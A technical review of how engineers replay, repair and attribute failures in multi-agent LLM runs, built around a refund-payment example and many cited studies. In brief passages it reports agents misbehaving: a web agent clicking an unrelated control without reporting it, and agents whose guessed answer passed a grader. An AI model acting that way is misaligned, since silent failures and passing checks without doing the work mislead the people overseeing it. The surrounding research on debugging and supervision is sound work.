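Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a result from repeated social dilemmas, games in which players choose whether to cooperate. When researchers replaced nearly all of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation, one model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The history stayed about the same length, so length can't explain the change. Weaker models responded less.

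The best evidence on reattribution comes from *The Self-Correction Illusion*, by Chen, Su and colleagues (2026). They placed a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim byte for byte as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. They measured how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

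The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks each. In ten of them, at least one outside role significantly raised the rate of explicit correction, and the best role raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama-3.3-70B on logic puzzles. The model never flagged the error in its own reasoning, but flagged it 93% of the time when the same claim came from the user.

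Chen and colleagues tested whether repeating the claim helped just by drawing attention to it. In one model, Qwen2.5-72B, they repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, and the correction rate rose by only 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The memory role added another 46.7 points, so it seems to account for most of the effect.

The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so the role changed what they flagged much more than what they finally answered. The finding is also limited because the researchers selected tasks on which the models had failed to correct themselves, and most of the models are old. Models that already flagged most errors had little room to improve, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error in every condition.

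The result is a reason to record the role under which each message arrives in a multi-agent system. A planner might check the policy agent's figure if it arrives as a tool result but accept it if the software copies it into the planner's own notes. These two cases would look the same in a trace that records only the words.

All four changes affect what the agent reads but not the outside world, which causes trouble if the mistake has already had consequences there. If the engineer restarts the shop's agents after step 6 with a history that shows a payment of 40 euros, the bank's records will still show 90, and the agents will face a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the full effect, the engineer has to branch before the payment or change the bank's records too. The difference can be large. In ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9%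 of bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they started from the results of earlier work.

### One experiment on the refund

The trace couldn't settle whether the planner copied the 90 euros from the policy agent's message or from the order. Repairing the history can, if the engineer sets up the comparison carefully:

1. Rebuild the run from recorded results up to the point where the planner receives the policy agent's message.
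2. Replace the payment tool with a fake one that returns a confirmation and sends no money.
3. Let the planner continue 20 times with the original message.
4. Let it continue another 20 times with a message that contains the figure of 40 euros and the current policy.
5. Count how often each group orders 90 euros, 40 euros or something else.

The attached policy has to change along with the figure. Otherwise the message would contradict its attachment, and the experiment would measure how the planner handles contradictions. The order, including its price of 90 euros, stays the same.

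Suppose the planner orders 90 euros in 18 of 20 continuations with the original message and 3 of 20 with the repaired one. The 95% intervals are roughly 70% to 97% and 5% to 36%, so the message clearly matters, and deleting the old policy should prevent most of these mistakes. If the planner still orders 90 euros in 17 of 20 continuations after the repair, it is probably using the order price, and the shop would have to change the planner's instructions instead.

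The experiment doesn't show whether the figure or the attached policy influenced the planner more. The engineer would have to change each separately to find out. It also doesn't show whether the policy agent would have reported the current policy correctly. To test that, the engineer has to branch at step 3 and replace the search result.

The 20 continuations with the original message are essential, as a much larger experiment in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates. Seven agents played Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles discuss whom to vote out. The researchers saved each game at the start of every day, then replayed the day with one player's messages rewritten in simpler, more elaborate or more polite language. They checked that the content stayed the same. All versions shared the same cached model calls up to the first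 rewritten message.

When the researchers replayed a day without rewriting anything, 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of the night actions differed from the original game. The largest effect of wording on votes was about 4 percentage points, and across 4,335 replays no effect on votes or night actions was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. About 16% of votes changed after a rewrite, and without the unedited replays for comparison, a researcher might well have attributed this to the wording.

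### The cost of testing every step

Forty continuations of a short refund run are affordable, but testing everything is not. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, give the cost of exhaustive replay as on the order of

T · |F| · N

model calls, where T is the number of events, |F| the number of kinds of intervention and N the number of repetitions. For a run of 50 steps, five kinds of intervention and 20 repetitions, this comes to 5,000 reruns.

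Each rerun also has to generate the remaining steps. In a 50-step run, a branch at step 1 generates 50 steps and a branch at step 50 generates one, so testing every step once requires 1,275 new steps. Testing five interventions per step, with 20 repetitions of each, requires 127,500. If each new step rereads a 10,000-token history from the cache for a tenth of a cent, the rereading alone costs about 128 dollars, which is more than the 50 euros the shop lost. At the uncached price of 2 cents, it costs 2,550 dollars.

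Forks avoid rerunning the steps before the branch, but they still rerun the steps after it. DoVer saves more computation by having a model read the trace first and then testing one hypothesis per trial. Cha and colleagues try to choose which steps to test without a language model. Their zero-replay method uses 13 features of the trace to predict which events a replay would show to be important. These features include an event's position in the network of messages and whether later steps retrieve it from memory. A small statistical model combines them in milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

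They trained and tested the predictor on 163,815 events from 37 families of traces. A replay program removed each event and measured how much the rest of the run changed. They then checked how many of a trace's five most important events were in the predictor's top five. On families it hadn't seen in training, the predictor found 93% of them. An earlier, simpler version found 73%, compared with 91% for a method that ran an average of 11.8 replays per trace and 45% for picking events at random. The high score for random picks suggests that many of the traces had few events to choose from, which makes the 93% less impressive.

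On Who&When, Cha and colleagues trained a similar model on the benchmark's own labels. It identified the exact step in 37% of the automatically assembled runs and 24% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 14% and 5% for random guessing. That is useful for a method that takes almost no compute to run, but an engineer who could test only one step would still test the wrong one most of the time.

The predictor may also transfer poorly to a system like the shop's. Most of its traces came from question-answering, summarisation and coding datasets converted into agent traces, and the replays were deterministic, unlike those of most live agents. Its importance labels also come from removing events. If the policy agent's message were removed, the planner might simply ask for it again and still pay 90 euros, so the message would seem unimportant even if correcting it would change the payment every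 time. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that other interventions would produce different labels. A shop that wants to know which corrections would help would have to train the predictor on reruns with corrections.

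## The first dispute: whether a replay reproduces the original run

Every experiment that changes one step starts from a rebuilt copy of the original run. If the copy is wrong, the engineer is explaining a run that never happened. Researchers disagree about how to rule this out. Some think it is enough for the log to pass its own checks. Nakajima, for example, calls a strict replay that finishes without an error "a proof that the run is reproducible". Pakhomov and Nijkamp want a measured rate of agreement with the live run.

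Part of the disagreement is about the word "reproducible". Nakajima calls a run reproducible if software can rebuild it from its log. Under the experimental view, live agents must also continue as they would have in the original run.

### What a log check establishes

Tools that replay entirely from a record get perfect scores. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a program that sits between an agent and the network and records every exchange. During a replay, it cuts off the network and answers from the record. Its fidelity was 1.0, the maximum, over 250 replays of five workloads. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) reports replaying six recorded failures 20 times each with no differences.

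These results are less impressive than they look, because a program that returns stored answers should return the same ones every time. In Chronicle's tests, even the original "model" was a simple deterministic stand-in, and Chawla and Koul acknowledge that they tested the replay mechanism and not a live provider. A failed check is more informative because it reveals an input that the recording missed, though a replay can pass even when the recording is incomplete. Chronicle counts how often the replay reaches each recorded operation, so it wouldn't detect a replay that called the shop's policy agent before its records agent instead of after. The tool in *Repair or Resample?*, like rr, guarantees a faithful replay only if the recording is complete.

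This kind of replay may be all a developer needs to test a repair to ordinary code. In one of Chronicle's incidents, a payment tool treated the order number as the refund amount. To test the repair, the developer plays back the model's faulty request and runs the repaired tool live to see whether it refuses. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to their repaired tools, and the tests caught every version that let the recorded unsafe action through. Tests that also played back the tool's result caught none of these versions, because the tool's code never ran.

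### Why the same request gets different answers

When the model runs live, engineers often set its temperature to zero so that it always chooses the most probable next token. The outputs of hosted models still vary at this setting, although in theory it removes chance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to how busy the server is.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

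A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics chip, group their additions differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busy server and a quiet one. This usually makes no difference, but if two possible next tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token.

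Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

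Small differences can grow over longer reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are especially sensitive to them, and that the number and version of the graphics chips affect the output, as does the batch size. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the server's load altered a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. If each of ten model calls in a multi-agent run had an independent 2.5% chance of changing, about 22% of runs would contain at least one changed answer.

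### The falling price of identical answers

A serving system is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever other requests share its batch. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describe batch-invariant modes for these two widely used open-source serving programs. Operators have to turn the modes on. SGLang's mode also works above temperature zero if the request includes a random seed.

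Deterministic modes are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 test, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%. These modes can also slow other customers' requests. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the throughput of a batch of eleven by 56%.

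Newer methods avoid most of this slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the model always receives inputs of a repeatable shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape, adding 5.4% to 6.9% to response times, while vLLM's own mode more than doubled them. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix the few batch-dependent values that influence which kernel runs. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes.

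A team that runs an open model can therefore get exact repetition with modest overhead, as long as it keeps the same hardware and software, while a team that rents a model depends on the provider. Shah notes that some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting, whereas a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a hosted model, with the same seed and a temperature of 1, and none of four comparable pairs of answers matched. On a server they controlled, 34 of 34 calls matched. The hosted test is tiny, and an intermediary may have discarded the seed, but it is a reason not to assume that a result from one server holds for another.

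### Identical snapshots, different continuations

A restored run can differ from the original even when a fixed script replaces the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found this by running such a script from 24 snapshots of a simulated environment, taken one third or two thirds of the way through tasks in six domains. A hash confirmed that each restored copy was identical. The script was written with the right answers, and it retried whenever a simulated tool failed.

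The failures came from a random-number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting seed. By the time of each snapshot, the live run had used part of the sequence. The snapshot didn't include its position in the sequence, so a restored copy started from the beginning and met different failures.

| Comparison, with one seed per state | Differences at a 5% failure rate | Differences at a 20% failure rate |
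|---|---|---|
| Live run and a second full run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by replaying the earlier steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot, with the generator's position restored too | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The five copies agreed with one another because they all restarted the random number sequence at the same wrong place. Restoring each snapshot several times and comparing the copies with one another would therefore have missed the error. The copies differed from the live run about as often as if they had drawn unrelated random numbers, which would have produced differences in roughly 45% and 84% of states.

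The final grades also didn't reveal the difference. They matched in every comparison because the script retried until it succeeded. At the shop, a planner run by a language model might respond to a failed payment by trying again, asking an employee or giving up. The same hidden difference could therefore matter more there, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure that.

This experiment is strong evidence that matching hashes don't prove a restore is faithful. It is weaker evidence against replay in general, because replaying the earlier steps worked every time and the snapshots were easy to fix once the researchers knew what was missing.

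### The AppWorld audit

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, looked for similar problems in archived runs. They took all 71 failed runs from a collection produced with GPT-4o in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agents had acted by writing code, so Liu and Lu could rerun that code without calling a model. They replayed each run twice with the settings listed in its record and twice with the random-number generator also reset before every interaction, for a total of 284 replays.

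How many runs passed depended on what had to match:

| What had to match in both replays | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes, and the verdict with its test counts | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and the verdict with its test counts | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| The verdict with its test counts | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Under the strictest rule, 26 rejected runs passed once the generator was reset. Most rejections under the declared settings came from a trivial text difference, the expiry of a login token. Of the 25 runs rejected for that reason, 24 went on to reach the right database state, and one was too slow to finish. In four other runs, the stored data differed, including users' records in the phone app. One archived run never finished under either setting, so its final state is unknown.

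Ignoring the printed text and accepting the extra runs is reasonable when the code is fixed, but a live agent reads the text and might react to it.

Even the strictest rule passed two replays that differed in a relevant way. One run, which logged in 20 times, passed under both settings with identical database contents. The logins produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings, but the same token every time with the resets. Liu and Lu then added the same short program to the end of both replays. The program logged out and then tried to change a playlist using an earlier token. This worked in the replay with 20 different tokens, but in the other the app refused because logging out had cancelled the only token. An engineer who branched from these two replays could get opposite results from the same edit.

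The audit's percentages may not apply elsewhere, because it covers one old version of AppWorld and one family of agents, and Liu and Lu found no differences when they checked 12 runs from another benchmark. But the playlist example is enough to show that two replays can pass the same checks and still support different continuations.

### The same decision by a different route

When the agents themselves run again, agreement also depends on what is compared. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined 2,957 runs of agents that reviewed suspicious transactions or repaired faulty financial data. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three attempts in 84% of cases. It used the same set of tools in 56% of cases and called them in the same order in 26%.

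In all three attempts on one record with a negative price, the model decided to quarantine the record, but only one attempt included a recorded call to the tool that alerts a person. An auditor who compared only the decisions would find no difference between the attempts. On the transaction task, another model sometimes called the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

The models are old, and the software entered a default label whenever it couldn't find a decision in the model's answer, which may have inflated the agreement on decisions. Comparisons between models also need the same number of attempts. If an agent independently gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* attempts all agree is

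0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ,

or 73% for three attempts and 43% for eight. Khatchadourian's hosted models had three attempts per case and the local ones eight, so their rates are not directly comparable.

### Exact agreement and agreement in distribution

Two standards of agreement are at issue. A replay agrees exactly if it produces the same sequence of events as the live run when both receive the same random inputs. It agrees in distribution if each outcome is equally likely in both:

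P(Y_replay = y) = P(Y_live = y) for every outcome *y*.

Two continuations can follow the same distribution and still differ, just as two fair coins land on different sides half the time. If the planner orders 90 euros in 90% of continuations and one other amount in the rest, two faithful continuations will order the same amount with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. An 18% rate of disagreement with the live run would therefore not indicate a bad restore.

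Which standard the shop needs depends on what it wants to claim:

| Claim | Agreement needed |
|---|---|
| The recorded answers lead the shop's code to pay 90 euros | exact, with stored answers |
| The agents really produced this log, and nobody wrote it afterwards | exact, with the model running again |
| In this very run, the current policy would have led to 40 euros | exact, with the same random inputs before and after the change |
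| The current policy makes a 90-euro payment less likely | in distribution, with many continuations |

*Reproducible Agent Trajectory* argues that if anyone can rerun the agent and get the same steps, an invented log can be detected. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) requires exact replay when researchers run one set of recorded proposals under several sets of rules, because otherwise they couldn't separate the effect of the rules from leftover randomness.

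Most practical questions about agents belong in the table's last row. The shop wants to prevent future mistakes, so it needs to know the probability of a wrong payment more than the exact words of one planner. Requiring exact replay would rule out experiments on most hosted models for little benefit.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) goes further and compares only the properties that later steps use. For the refund, these might be the amount, the recipient and the approval, so two differently worded payment instructions would count as the same. This is sensible if the list of properties is complete, but the login tokens in AppWorld are the kind of property that somebody would leave off.

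### When the original conditions no longer exist

If the shop deletes the old policy and then reruns the refund live, the search returns the current policy and the planner orders a 40-euro refund. The original mistake then seems impossible to reproduce, even though the planner may be as careless as before. Khatchadourian therefore distinguishes a live rerun, in which tools may return new data, from a replay against a frozen environment.

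A replay can freeze a website by storing its responses, but this fails if the agent opens a page that the original run never visited. The software must then stop, fetch the current page or invent a response, and the engineer should decide which in advance. *Proof of Execution* (2026) guarantees only that a faithful replay is consistent with the recorded conditions, which may no longer match the outside world.

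A retired model is harder to replace. Its recorded answers can still be replayed, as Liu and Lu did with runs from a 2024 model, but nobody can get a new answer from it after changing a step. Using its successor instead tests the successor's behavior. Chronicle stores the model's version with each call, so an engineer can at least detect the mismatch. If the shop rents its models, it should run any important experiments before the provider withdraws them. If it uses an open model, it can keep a copy of the weights and the serving software.

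Irreversible actions restrict live replay even when everything else is available. Chawla and Koul advise running destructive tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. The copy must still behave like the original, because a fake bank that accepts every payment can't show how the planner would respond when the real bank rejects a duplicate. Mandl and colleagues point out that some workflows can undo a step with a compensating one, such as reclaiming an overpayment, and that irreversible effects may need a check beforehand.

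### A measurement that would settle it

For a particular system, an engineer could settle the dispute with a test on new runs in a sandbox. The old refund is no use for this, because it happened only once and the shop can't observe what else the planner might have done. The test could go as follows:

1. Choose the claim the replay must support, the outcomes to compare and the largest acceptable difference.
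2. Save the system at many points, including some after random tool failures and some where several agents share memory.
3. From each point, let the live system continue without restoring anything.
4. Restore the saved state in a separate process and let it continue with its history unedited.
5. Repeat both kinds of continuation if the model's answers vary, to measure how much they differ without any fault in the restore.
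6. Deliberately omit something from a few saved states, such as the position of the random-number generator, and check that the comparison detects it.

If the claim is that a replay matches the original run exactly, one unexplained difference is enough to reject it. Finding no differences is less decisive. If 24 randomly chosen states all match, the true rate of differences could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Lowering that limit below 1% would take about 370 states, all matching.

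Showing agreement in distribution also takes more runs than a small team might expect. Suppose the shop will accept a difference of up to 10 percentage points, and the planner orders 90 euros in 45 of 50 live continuations and 44 of 50 restored ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +14 points, which exceeds the limit, so the restore hasn't passed. With the same rates in 200 continuations of each kind, the interval would be about −4 to +8 points, and the shop could use the replay for claims about how often the planner orders 90 euros.

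## The second dispute: whether the experiments identify the cause

A replay that passes such a test correctly restores the agents to an earlier point in the run. If they then succeed with a correction, the correction still may not have removed the cause of the failure, because they might have succeeded on a second try without it. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often that happens. They also disagree about which of several causes an experiment should identify.

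### Repair or luck

The largest measurement is in *Repair or Resample?*, which ran 200 web tasks through each of the multi-agent frameworks AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and these make up the SymFail dataset. In each failure, three annotators independently marked the earliest step where the error was visible and somebody could have acted on it, and a fourth settled the final label. The first three chose the same step in 74% of the failures.

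The team then tried to reproduce each failure. A complete rerun did so only 67.97% of the time, even at temperature zero. SymTrace, the team's replay tool, supplied the recorded results up to the labelled step and let the agents continue from there, which raised the rate to 80.78%. It might have helped more if the errors had come later, because in 71% of the failures it could reuse only two or three recorded steps. When it could reuse at least nine, it beat a complete rerun by about 26 percentage points.

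The team also compared ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at a suspicious step, with advice that fits the symptom | 1 | 20.15% |
| Rerun the whole task without guidance | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after the agents look for mistakes in their own answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with guidance from a critic agent | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Restart at a random step, without evidence about the symptom | 1 | 3.73% |
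| Restart at the last step, without evidence about the symptom | 1 | 1.31% |

Self-criticism and outside criticism did no better than trying again. This casts doubt on the success rates that other studies report after several rounds of feedback, because extra attempts help even if the feedback is useless. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in three attempts 49% of the time.

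A run can also succeed by luck. The team repeated each of 54 successful runs three times. At least one repeat failed for 39 of the 54 runs, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed overall. A developer who compares one failed run with one successful run after a correction therefore learns very little about whether the correction caused the success.

A rerun can produce a correct answer without fixing the original fault. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages that the agents retrieved didn't contain the weather records. An unguided rerun produced the answer 30%, which the grading program accepted, although the agents acknowledged relying on general historical patterns.

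The 20.15% is much harder to attribute to luck, since that method had only one attempt. But the team tested the choice of step and the advice together. The restarts at random steps lacked both, so the advantage may come from finding the right step, from the advice, or from the combination. The result is good evidence that targeted help works, but weaker evidence that the suspicious step caused the failure, because restarting from another step with good advice might also have succeeded.

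Luck can also distort the scores of individual steps. Bonagiri and colleagues give a step a responsibility score of 1 if at least one of its replacements turns failure into success. If live agents would recover by themselves 20% of the time and the software tried three replacements per step, almost half of the harmless steps would get a score of 1.

### Subtracting the placebo

*ReplayRCA* corrects for luck with the placebo, an unchanged restart at the same step. It defines causal repair as

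causal repair = success rate after the fix − success rate after the placebo,

with five continuations for each rate. The tests take place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online retailer, where small models handle refunds, product recalls and stock. A program checks the result, including refunds to the cent, so the score doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

The model under test reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. It can't add advice for the agent, because the software discards or shortens any free text. This avoids the main ambiguity in SymTrace's repair experiment. Before each test, the software re-executes the recorded actions and checks that every observation matches the recording byte for byte.

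Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models diagnose failures better. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the fourth-highest success rate after its fixes, at 53.2%, but ranked ninth in causal repair, at +42.3 points, because the placebo, an unchanged restart at its chosen step, also succeeded fairly often.

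The researchers selected failures that retrying rarely fixes. An agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and restarting it unchanged at its first irreversible action could succeed at most once in five tries. The placebo would probably account for more of the apparent success on a team's ordinary failures.

One of the 62 failures involved refunds for late deliveries. The agent issued a series of refunds and then emailed the customer, and the checker's only complaint was that the email was missing or incomplete. The thirteen models proposed these corrections:

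| Correction | Models | Successes after the fix | Successes after the placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund 12.26 euros instead of 2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

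The correction at step 42 was one step away from the most successful correction, but it changed a refund that was apparently already right. The agent couldn't take the money back. When the original refund was left in place, the agent wrote a new email and succeeded in three of five continuations.

Five continuations are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% interval for three successes in five is roughly 23% to 88%, and for none in five it is 0% to 43%. The average over 62 failures is more reliable than the score for any single diagnosis.

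A positive average effect can also hide harm. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, studied agents that could recover from a faulty observation by asking their environment for a new one. They continued each run twice from the same saved state, once with this recovery step and once without it. A rescue is a run that succeeds only with the recovery step, and a harm is a run that succeeds only without it. The average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so a gain of 10 runs in 100 could mean 10 rescues and no harms, or 30 rescues and 20 harms.

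Xiao and colleagues could count rescues and harms because they had the model always choose its most probable next token, so each branch had one outcome. When agents decide partly at random, an engineer sees only two success rates. Suppose the shop's planner pays correctly in 40% of placebo continuations and 50% of corrected ones. The correction may have rescued between 10% and 50% of the runs, and the engineer can't tell from those rates alone whether it would have rescued one particular customer's refund.

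### Agreeing on the step and repairing the run

*ReplayRCA* also compared causal repair with step accuracy, counting a step as correct if the other models chose it most often. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models most, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Some of that mismatch is probably noise. When the researchers randomly split the failures in half, the causal-repair rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.47. The labels also came from other models rather than people who had studied the runs. Agreement was still useful, since diagnoses at the most popular step had a causal repair of +48.1, compared with +30.5 elsewhere. The last-step shortcut scores well on some labelled benchmarks but did badly here. When the researchers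 forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

A model may be better at explaining failures than at preventing them. In a live version of the test, a supervising model reviewed each irreversible action before the agent carried it out. It could replace one action per run and was not told whether the run would otherwise fail. Four models took both tests on the same 62 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it diagnosed the finished runs but 30.6 when it intervened live. The other three showed no statistically significant difference between the tests.

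GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early. In 81% of the failing runs, its live intervention made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent then had to make the important decision itself and could repeat its mistake. Diagnosing a finished run may also be easier partly because the supervisor is told that the run failed. The shop should therefore test a supervisor on live runs before relying on it, even if its explanations of past failures are excellent. Only one model showed this gap between diagnosis and live intervention, so it is unclear how common the gap is.

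### More than one cause

In the late-delivery run, looking up an order at step 34 and changing the email at step 43 both made success more likely. *ReplayRCA* accepts both as repairs but warns that "Effective intervention is not root-cause attribution". Someone who wants to know where the failure began needs another rule for choosing between them.

Like Who&When, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) picks the earliest step whose correction would save the run, although correcting a later step may work just as well. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes reporting a set of plausible steps, with a reason for each, because several attributions can be valid at once.

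The disputed labels that Ma and colleagues found in Who&When support this proposal. In nine of their 14 uncertain cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task. Five cases involved poor coordination. In one of these, an orchestrator told a web agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Blaming either agent alone would leave out the other's mistake. In seven cases, some of which also had these problems, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step.

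Correcting one step at a time also misses causes when two or more are each sufficient. Suppose either of the planner's two 90-euro figures, the one in the message or the order price, would have been enough to produce the wrong payment. Correcting only the message or hiding only the order price would then leave the payment unchanged, although the two figures together explain it.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, handle such cases with a degree of responsibility from the philosophical and mathematical literature on causation:

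ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|).

X is a smallest set of causes that, if changed together, would prevent the outcome. W is the set of other facts that must stay as they were for the change to work. For the two figures, X has two members and W is empty, so each figure gets a responsibility of ½. If the wrong payment had instead required both the old policy and the skipped date check, each would get a responsibility of 1 rather than the ½ that the Shapley value assigns, because degrees of responsibility are not shares of a total.

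Du and Chen rerun the system to check each cause before they report it. They judge fault separately, by asking what each agent was obliged to do and whether it did so. The order price of the headphones may have helped cause the wrong payment, but recording it was not a mistake.

### A chain with a known answer

The choice of question matters even in a system simple enough to calculate by hand. Mahale demonstrates this with a chain of four steps, here called A to D. A, B and C each take the value 0 or 1 with equal probability. B represents a retrieval, such as a search for the refund policy. D represents the action that carries out the decision, and it copies B 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome is

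y = 0.5 · B + 0.5 · D.

A and C don't affect anything. In the recorded run, A was 0 and the other three steps were 1, so y was 1. To measure how much a step mattered, an engineer can have the agent make that decision again and compare the average outcome with the recorded one. The result depends on what happens to the later steps.

One option is to let every later step make a new random choice, as Shah does. If the engineer restarts at B, both B and D equal 1 half the time. The outcome averages 0.5, and B gets a total effect of −0.5. If the engineer restarts at A, B makes a new choice too because it comes later. The outcome again averages 0.5, so A also gets −0.5, although it does nothing. Mahale proves that A and B have equal effects on every possible run of this chain, so more repetitions would not distinguish A from B.

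The other option is to reuse the recorded run's random draws for all later steps, a technique called common random numbers. When the engineer changes A, nothing else changes, so A's total effect is 0. When the engineer changes B, D still copies it, as in the recorded run, and B's total effect is −0.5. This version measures what would have happened in the same run if only that one decision had been different.

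| Step | Total effect, new random draws | Total effect, recorded random draws | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| C: no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| D: action | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The direct effect is the part of a step's influence that doesn't pass through later decisions. The engineer measures B's direct effect by changing B while holding D at its recorded value of 1. The outcome then averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 is the mediated effect, which occurs because changing B also changes D.

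### What a zero means

Reusing the recorded draws removes the false effects of A and C, but a step with a total effect of zero can still have affected the outcome. In about one run in ten, D does the opposite of B. Suppose B was 1 and D was 0, so y was 0.5. If the engineer changes B to 0, the same random draw makes D equal 1, and y is still 0.5. B's total effect is exactly zero because its effect through D cancels its direct effect of −0.25.

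The two paths cancel exactly only when they have equal weight, and Mahale found no exact zeros at the other weights tested. Partial cancellation can still be misleading. With weights of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for D, the total effect in this run would be only −0.1, compared with a direct effect of −0.3.

In real systems, a single step could plausibly influence a decision in opposite directions. A retrieved document, for example, might support a payment and also prompt a checking agent to object to it. In one of Mahale's examples, a step has a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, for a total of +0.30. As a share of the total, the mediated effect would be 133%.

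Restarting the agent also gives a zero for a step whose decision never varies, so Mahale recommends reporting how often the new decision differed from the old one.

Direct effects have a weakness too, because they may describe behaviour that rarely occurs. When the engineer changes B to 0 and holds D at 1, the chain is in a state that it would reach only one time in ten. The equivalent in the shop would be giving the planner the current policy and forcing it to order 90 euros anyway.

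*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates effects in a more realistic simulation, in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient for sepsis. The treatment failed, but the model estimated an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the assistant at one step. About 46% of the effect of overriding came from how the clinician and assistant would have acted afterwards, and 54% from changes in the patient's condition. Such calculations depend on how the randomness is modelled, and Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that two models can fit all the observed data equally well but give different answers about what would have happened in a particular run.

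### Two defensible rules

Mahale also compared two rules for choosing the responsible step on 60 runs of the chain. Shah's point-of-commitment rule selected D in all 60. The other rule, which picks the step with the largest total effect under the recorded random draws, selected B in 52.

Both rules worked correctly. Shah's rule identifies the last step at which the outcome could have been changed, which is useful to someone deciding where to put a final check. The other rule identifies the step at which the agent's own choice made the most difference in that run, which is more useful to someone looking for the source of bad information. If a report names only "the cause", readers can't tell which rule was used.

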